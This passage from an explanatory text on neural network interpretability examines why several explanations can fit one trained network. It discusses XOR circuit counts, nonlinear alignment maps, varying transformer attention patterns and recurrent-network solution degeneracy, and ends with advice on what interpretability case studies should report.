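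The linear approximation was less accurate but still identified information that the network uses. Removing its four most important directions from the images cut the network's accuracy to below 50 per cent. Removing all ten left it close to guessing, although a person could still recognise the digits.

Even a perfect approximation would describe only how a network's outputs depend on its inputs. The function (x1 − x2)² matches the ReLU version of the XOR network on all four inputs, but none of that network's neurons computes the difference between the switches.

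## When several explanations fit the same network

Several explanations of one trained network can pass all the same tests, and training more networks can't settle which explanation is right. Rival explanations can also arise because networks trained on the same task may work differently from each other, which better tests on a single network can't reveal.

### Counting the explanations of one network

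In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues measured the ambiguity within single networks. They trained networks on logical functions of two binary inputs, such as XOR. Each network had two hidden layers of two to five neurons, few enough to test candidate explanations exhaustively. They searched with two strategies modelled on common practice.

The "where-then-what" search ran subsets of the neurons and connections as separate networks and kept those that still classified perfectly. To interpret each of these circuits, it assigned a logic gate, such as AND, to every neuron and kept the assignments consistent with the activations. The "what-then-where" search started with a logical formula for the task and aligned the formula's intermediate steps with groups of neurons. It kept the alignments with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, meaning that the formula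 and the network gave the same answer after every activation swap.

One XOR network with three neurons per hidden layer had 85 perfect circuits and 45,543 interpretations of them, an average of 536 per circuit. Testing only two formulas on the same network produced 159 perfect alignments. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 in the formula search. No network had only one interpretation. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had fewer spare neurons.

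These counts include many explanations that barely differ. In the example network, let A be "at least one is on", represented by h1, and B be "both are on", represented by h2. The last step could then be "A and not B" or "A differs from B". These disagree only when B is true and A is false, which no input produces. Méloux and colleagues list all 24 interpretations of one circuit, and many of them differ only in this way. On the four real inputs, the 24 interpretations amount to six different ways to label the neurons.

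A swap can distinguish between such explanations. Copying h1 from (0,0) into the run on (1,1) gives h1 = 0 and h2 = 1, so the output is −2 and the class is 0. "A and not B" predicts class 0, while "A differs from B" predicts class 1.

The formulas that pass the swap test can also be very similar. In one network, 4 of 56 formulas for XOR passed. Two of them are "at least one and not both" and "not (both or none)", which make the same distinctions with the labels reversed. The other two add a redundant check that at least one switch is on.

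It was less clear where that network carried out the steps, because "at least one is on" fitted either of two neurons. This can also happen in the example network if we replace h2 with two identical neurons, each with an output weight of −1. Copying the value of just one of them from (1,1) into (1,0) lowers the output from 1 to 0 and changes the class. Copying its value in the opposite direction raises the output from 0 to 1 and also changes the class. All 16 swaps give the answer that "both are on" predicts, whether the investigator aligns this concept with the first neuron, the second or both.

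Causal scrubbing rules out the two single-copy explanations, because each implies that the other copy doesn't matter. But the class changes if the run on (1,0) receives the omitted copy's value from (1,1). Interchange intervention accuracy doesn't detect this error because it never alters the parts an explanation leaves out. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring a causal reason for leaving out any part of the network.

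The ambiguity also appears outside logic gates. In a larger network trained to distinguish handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers, with three neurons each, contained 3,209 perfect circuits. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that in pre-trained language models, alternative groups of neurons were common when a model had low confidence in its answer and less common when its confidence was high.

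### Maps that do the network's work

In those searches, each concept had to occupy whole neurons. Distributed alignment search relaxes this by rotating the activations before each swap and rotating them back afterwards. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the rotation can be any invertible map, including a nonlinear one. They proved that any algorithm for a task then aligns perfectly with any network, under five assumptions:

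- The possible inputs can be numbered, even if the list never ends.
- Every layer gives different inputs different activations.
- In every layer, some activation vector leads to each possible output.
- The network's layers and neurons can accommodate the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

The proof covers swaps that use values from real inputs, as alignment searches do in practice. It works because a flexible map can look up any variable the algorithm needs from activations that identify the input. After a swap, the map can translate the result into activations that produce the required answer.

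The XOR network's hidden layer is small enough to write such a map by hand:

- u1 = h3
- u2 = h1 − h3
- u3 = h2 − u1·u2

On real inputs, u1 equals x1, u2 equals x2 and u3 is 0. The map is invertible, since h3 = u1, h1 = u1 + u2 and h2 = u3 + u1·u2. One possible explanation is that the hidden layer only stores the two switches and the network compares them afterwards. Copying u1 from one input to another and mapping back to h1, h2 and h3 always gives the exact activations the second input would have if its x1 were set to the first input's value, so every swap is consistent with this explanation.

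The claim is still wrong. After the hidden layer, the network computes only a weighted sum, which cannot compare two switches. The nonlinear step, the product u1·u2, is in the map, not the network. The map also takes x1 from h3, which has no effect on the output.

No linear map could support this claim. Copying x1 from (1,0) into (0,1) should change the class from 1 to 0, and so should copying it from (0,1) into (1,0). But with a linear map, these two edits change the output by equal and opposite amounts, so they can't both lower it.

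Sutter and colleagues also tested how easily such maps can be trained by repeating the hierarchical-equality experiment, in which a network checks whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both match or both differ. With linear maps, the scores for "the left pair matches" were much lower in the last hidden layer, similar to what Geiger and colleagues had found. With nonlinear maps, they were nearly perfect in all three layers. The conclusion that the first layer represents this relation in a special way therefore depends on using linear maps. The most complex maps still scored over 80 per cent on a network with random weights.

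The second experiment used Pythia, a family of language models, and the task of completing a sentence with the name that has appeared only once. Only the two largest of the four sizes tested learned the task, but nonlinear maps aligned an algorithm for it with models of every size, and did so perfectly when the models were untrained. In practice, a good alignment doesn't require the fifth assumption, so a high score from a flexible map is very weak evidence about how a network works.

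### Networks that learn different solutions

Even the right explanation of one network might not apply to another trained on the same data. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* reported six kinds of solution to XOR with only two hidden neurons, and longer inputs allow more.

*Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2023) studied transformers that predict the next bracket in strings such as "[()]". When the next bracket must be a closing one, this amounts to classifying its type. The obvious algorithm keeps a stack of unclosed brackets and closes the most recent. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that attended to the last unclosed bracket, as this algorithm would suggest.

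Wen and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer doesn't need such a head. If the first layer supplies only each bracket's type and depth, the essential requirement on the second layer's attention is that the contributions of an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel, so a completed pair has no effect on later predictions. Many attention patterns satisfy this, including one that attends equally to every position. Redwood's bracket classifier also had a head with nearly even attention.

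Ordinary training produced widely varying attention patterns. Wen and colleagues trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer from 40 random starting points. On one test string, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was 2.20, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. All the transformers in these experiments were at least 97 per cent accurate on strings like those in training. When Wen and colleagues fixed the first layer's output, the difference fell to 0.24 in the version they measured.

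Networks with different attention patterns may still use the same algorithm, because all of the patterns may satisfy the same balance condition. But since the patterns vary, one head's attention pattern is poor evidence that a network uses a stack. Wen and colleagues also proved that two transformers can share a chosen weight matrix and still compute different functions, so inspecting a single matrix can be just as misleading.

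Recurrent networks show similar variety. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined 30 of them trained on running parity, the task of telling whether the number of 1s so far is odd, which extends XOR to longer inputs. All 30 were 100 per cent accurate. For each network, the experimenters looked for the smallest group of neurons whose activations, when copied from another input, made the network follow that input's parity more than 90 per cent of the time. The group had two neurons in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

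In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy Across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang and Rajan (2026) looked for the causes of such differences in 3,400 networks. "Solution degeneracy" means that networks with equally good training performance differ in other ways. The tasks were remembering signals, comparing two values after a delay, generating waves and tracking a position. They compared the networks' weights, their internal dynamics (how activations change over time) and their behaviour on sequences twice as long as those in training. The table shows whether each change made independently trained networks more or less alike.

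| change | dynamics | weights | behaviour on longer sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| harder task | more alike | less alike | more alike |
| stronger feature learning | more alike | less alike | less alike |
| larger network | more alike | more alike | more alike |
| penalties favouring simpler weights | more alike | more alike | more alike |

Feature learning means that training reshapes a network's internal representations instead of relying mainly on the random ones it started with. Huang and Rajan write in one sentence that feature learning makes behaviour more consistent, but their figure and the rest of their discussion match the table.

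The first two rows show that networks can have increasingly different weights while their dynamics converge, so comparing weights alone may exaggerate how differently they work. The experimenters kept the strength of feature learning constant to isolate the effect of size. Their result doesn't contradict the growing counts in the logic-gate networks, because larger networks may resemble each other more even as each one fits more explanations.

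### Ways to choose between explanations

Restricting the allowed maps excludes the false account of the XOR network. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, linear maps also tracked the model's progress on the task more closely than nonlinear maps did. But Sutter and colleagues know of no principle that guarantees a linear encoding, and they recommend linear maps only when there is reason to expect one. Some networks seem to encode concepts nonlinearly. Restrictions also don't guarantee a unique answer, since the logic-gate networks had many explanations even when the maps were restricted to whole neurons.

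Preferring the simplest explanation rules out needless steps, such as the redundant check in two of the XOR formulas. It doesn't help when two explanations are the same size, and it can favor a wrong one. For example, in the network with two copies of h2, an explanation with only one copy is simpler than the correct one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends simplicity and similar restrictions when there are too few observations to decide between explanations. When a network has several pathways that are each sufficient for the answer, the paper recommends more targeted interventions instead.

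New inputs can expose an explanation that only fits the old ones, but the new inputs have to differ in a way that matters. The nonlinear maps for Pythia did well on test sentences that reused names from training, but their accuracy was low when all the names were new, which suggests that the maps had partly memorised the names. With two switches there are no new inputs to try, so an investigator has to test new combinations of swaps.

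A network's mistakes are harder to predict than its correct answers, because any correct algorithm for the task predicts the correct answers. The row-by-row account of Casper's transformer predicted its mistakes better than the earlier account did. Wen and colleagues tested their transformers on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. Transformers that violated the balance condition more tended to be less accurate. A training penalty that reduced the violations also improved accuracy, but this is less independent evidence than the correlation, because the penalty directly taught the networks to ignore completed brackets. Mistakes can't help distinguish between explanations of the XOR network, because it makes none.

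Repeating the analysis over several training seeds shows whether a finding is typical, but not whether the explanation of any one network is right, since a flawed method could give the same wrong answer every time. The seeds may also agree because the training procedure favours certain solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) penalised new networks when their activity resembled that of earlier ones. This produced solutions that standard training had not found, and some of them did better on difficult new conditions.

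Finally, an investigator can accept several explanations. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if the purpose is prediction or control, and compare such explanations to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe different things but predict the same results. The investigator then has to check that the explanations support the same predictions. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found different circuits that implemented the same function in language models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) found that its own rival circuits were not interchangeable. For the XOR network, "A and not B" and "A differs from B" predict the answers to real inputs equally well, but only "A and not B" correctly predicts what happens when someone alters h1.

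### What a case study should report

Readers can judge an explanation only if they know which alternatives it was compared with. A case study should therefore report at least four things, shown here for the original XOR network.

| item | XOR network |
|---|---|
| claim | h1 counts the switches that are on, h2 detects that both are on, the output is h1 − 2·h2, and h3 has no effect |
| tests passed | the predicted output after every swap of one neuron between inputs; causal scrubbing with no loss |
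| rivals tried | h1 as "at least one is on" predicts every class but not every output; "A differs from B" fails a swap; "the hidden layer only stores the switches" needs a nonlinear map |
| behaviour left unexplained | none on the four inputs; the claim does not cover switches set between 0 and 1 |

The claim should specify the algorithm, its location and the kind of map that connects them. It should also specify whether it covers one network or every network trained the same way. If it covers every such network, the number of seeds should be reported with the tests. The examples used in the tests should be reported too, because *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that replacing them with equivalent ones can produce a substantially different circuit.

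The competing explanations should include at least one that the investigator expected to succeed. A network with random weights is also a useful comparison, as it is with probes.

The last row will rarely be empty for a trained network. Giving a percentage, as Heimersheim and Hobbhahn did for Casper's image classifier, is a good start. Listing the inputs involved is better, because someone with a rival explanation can test it on those cases.
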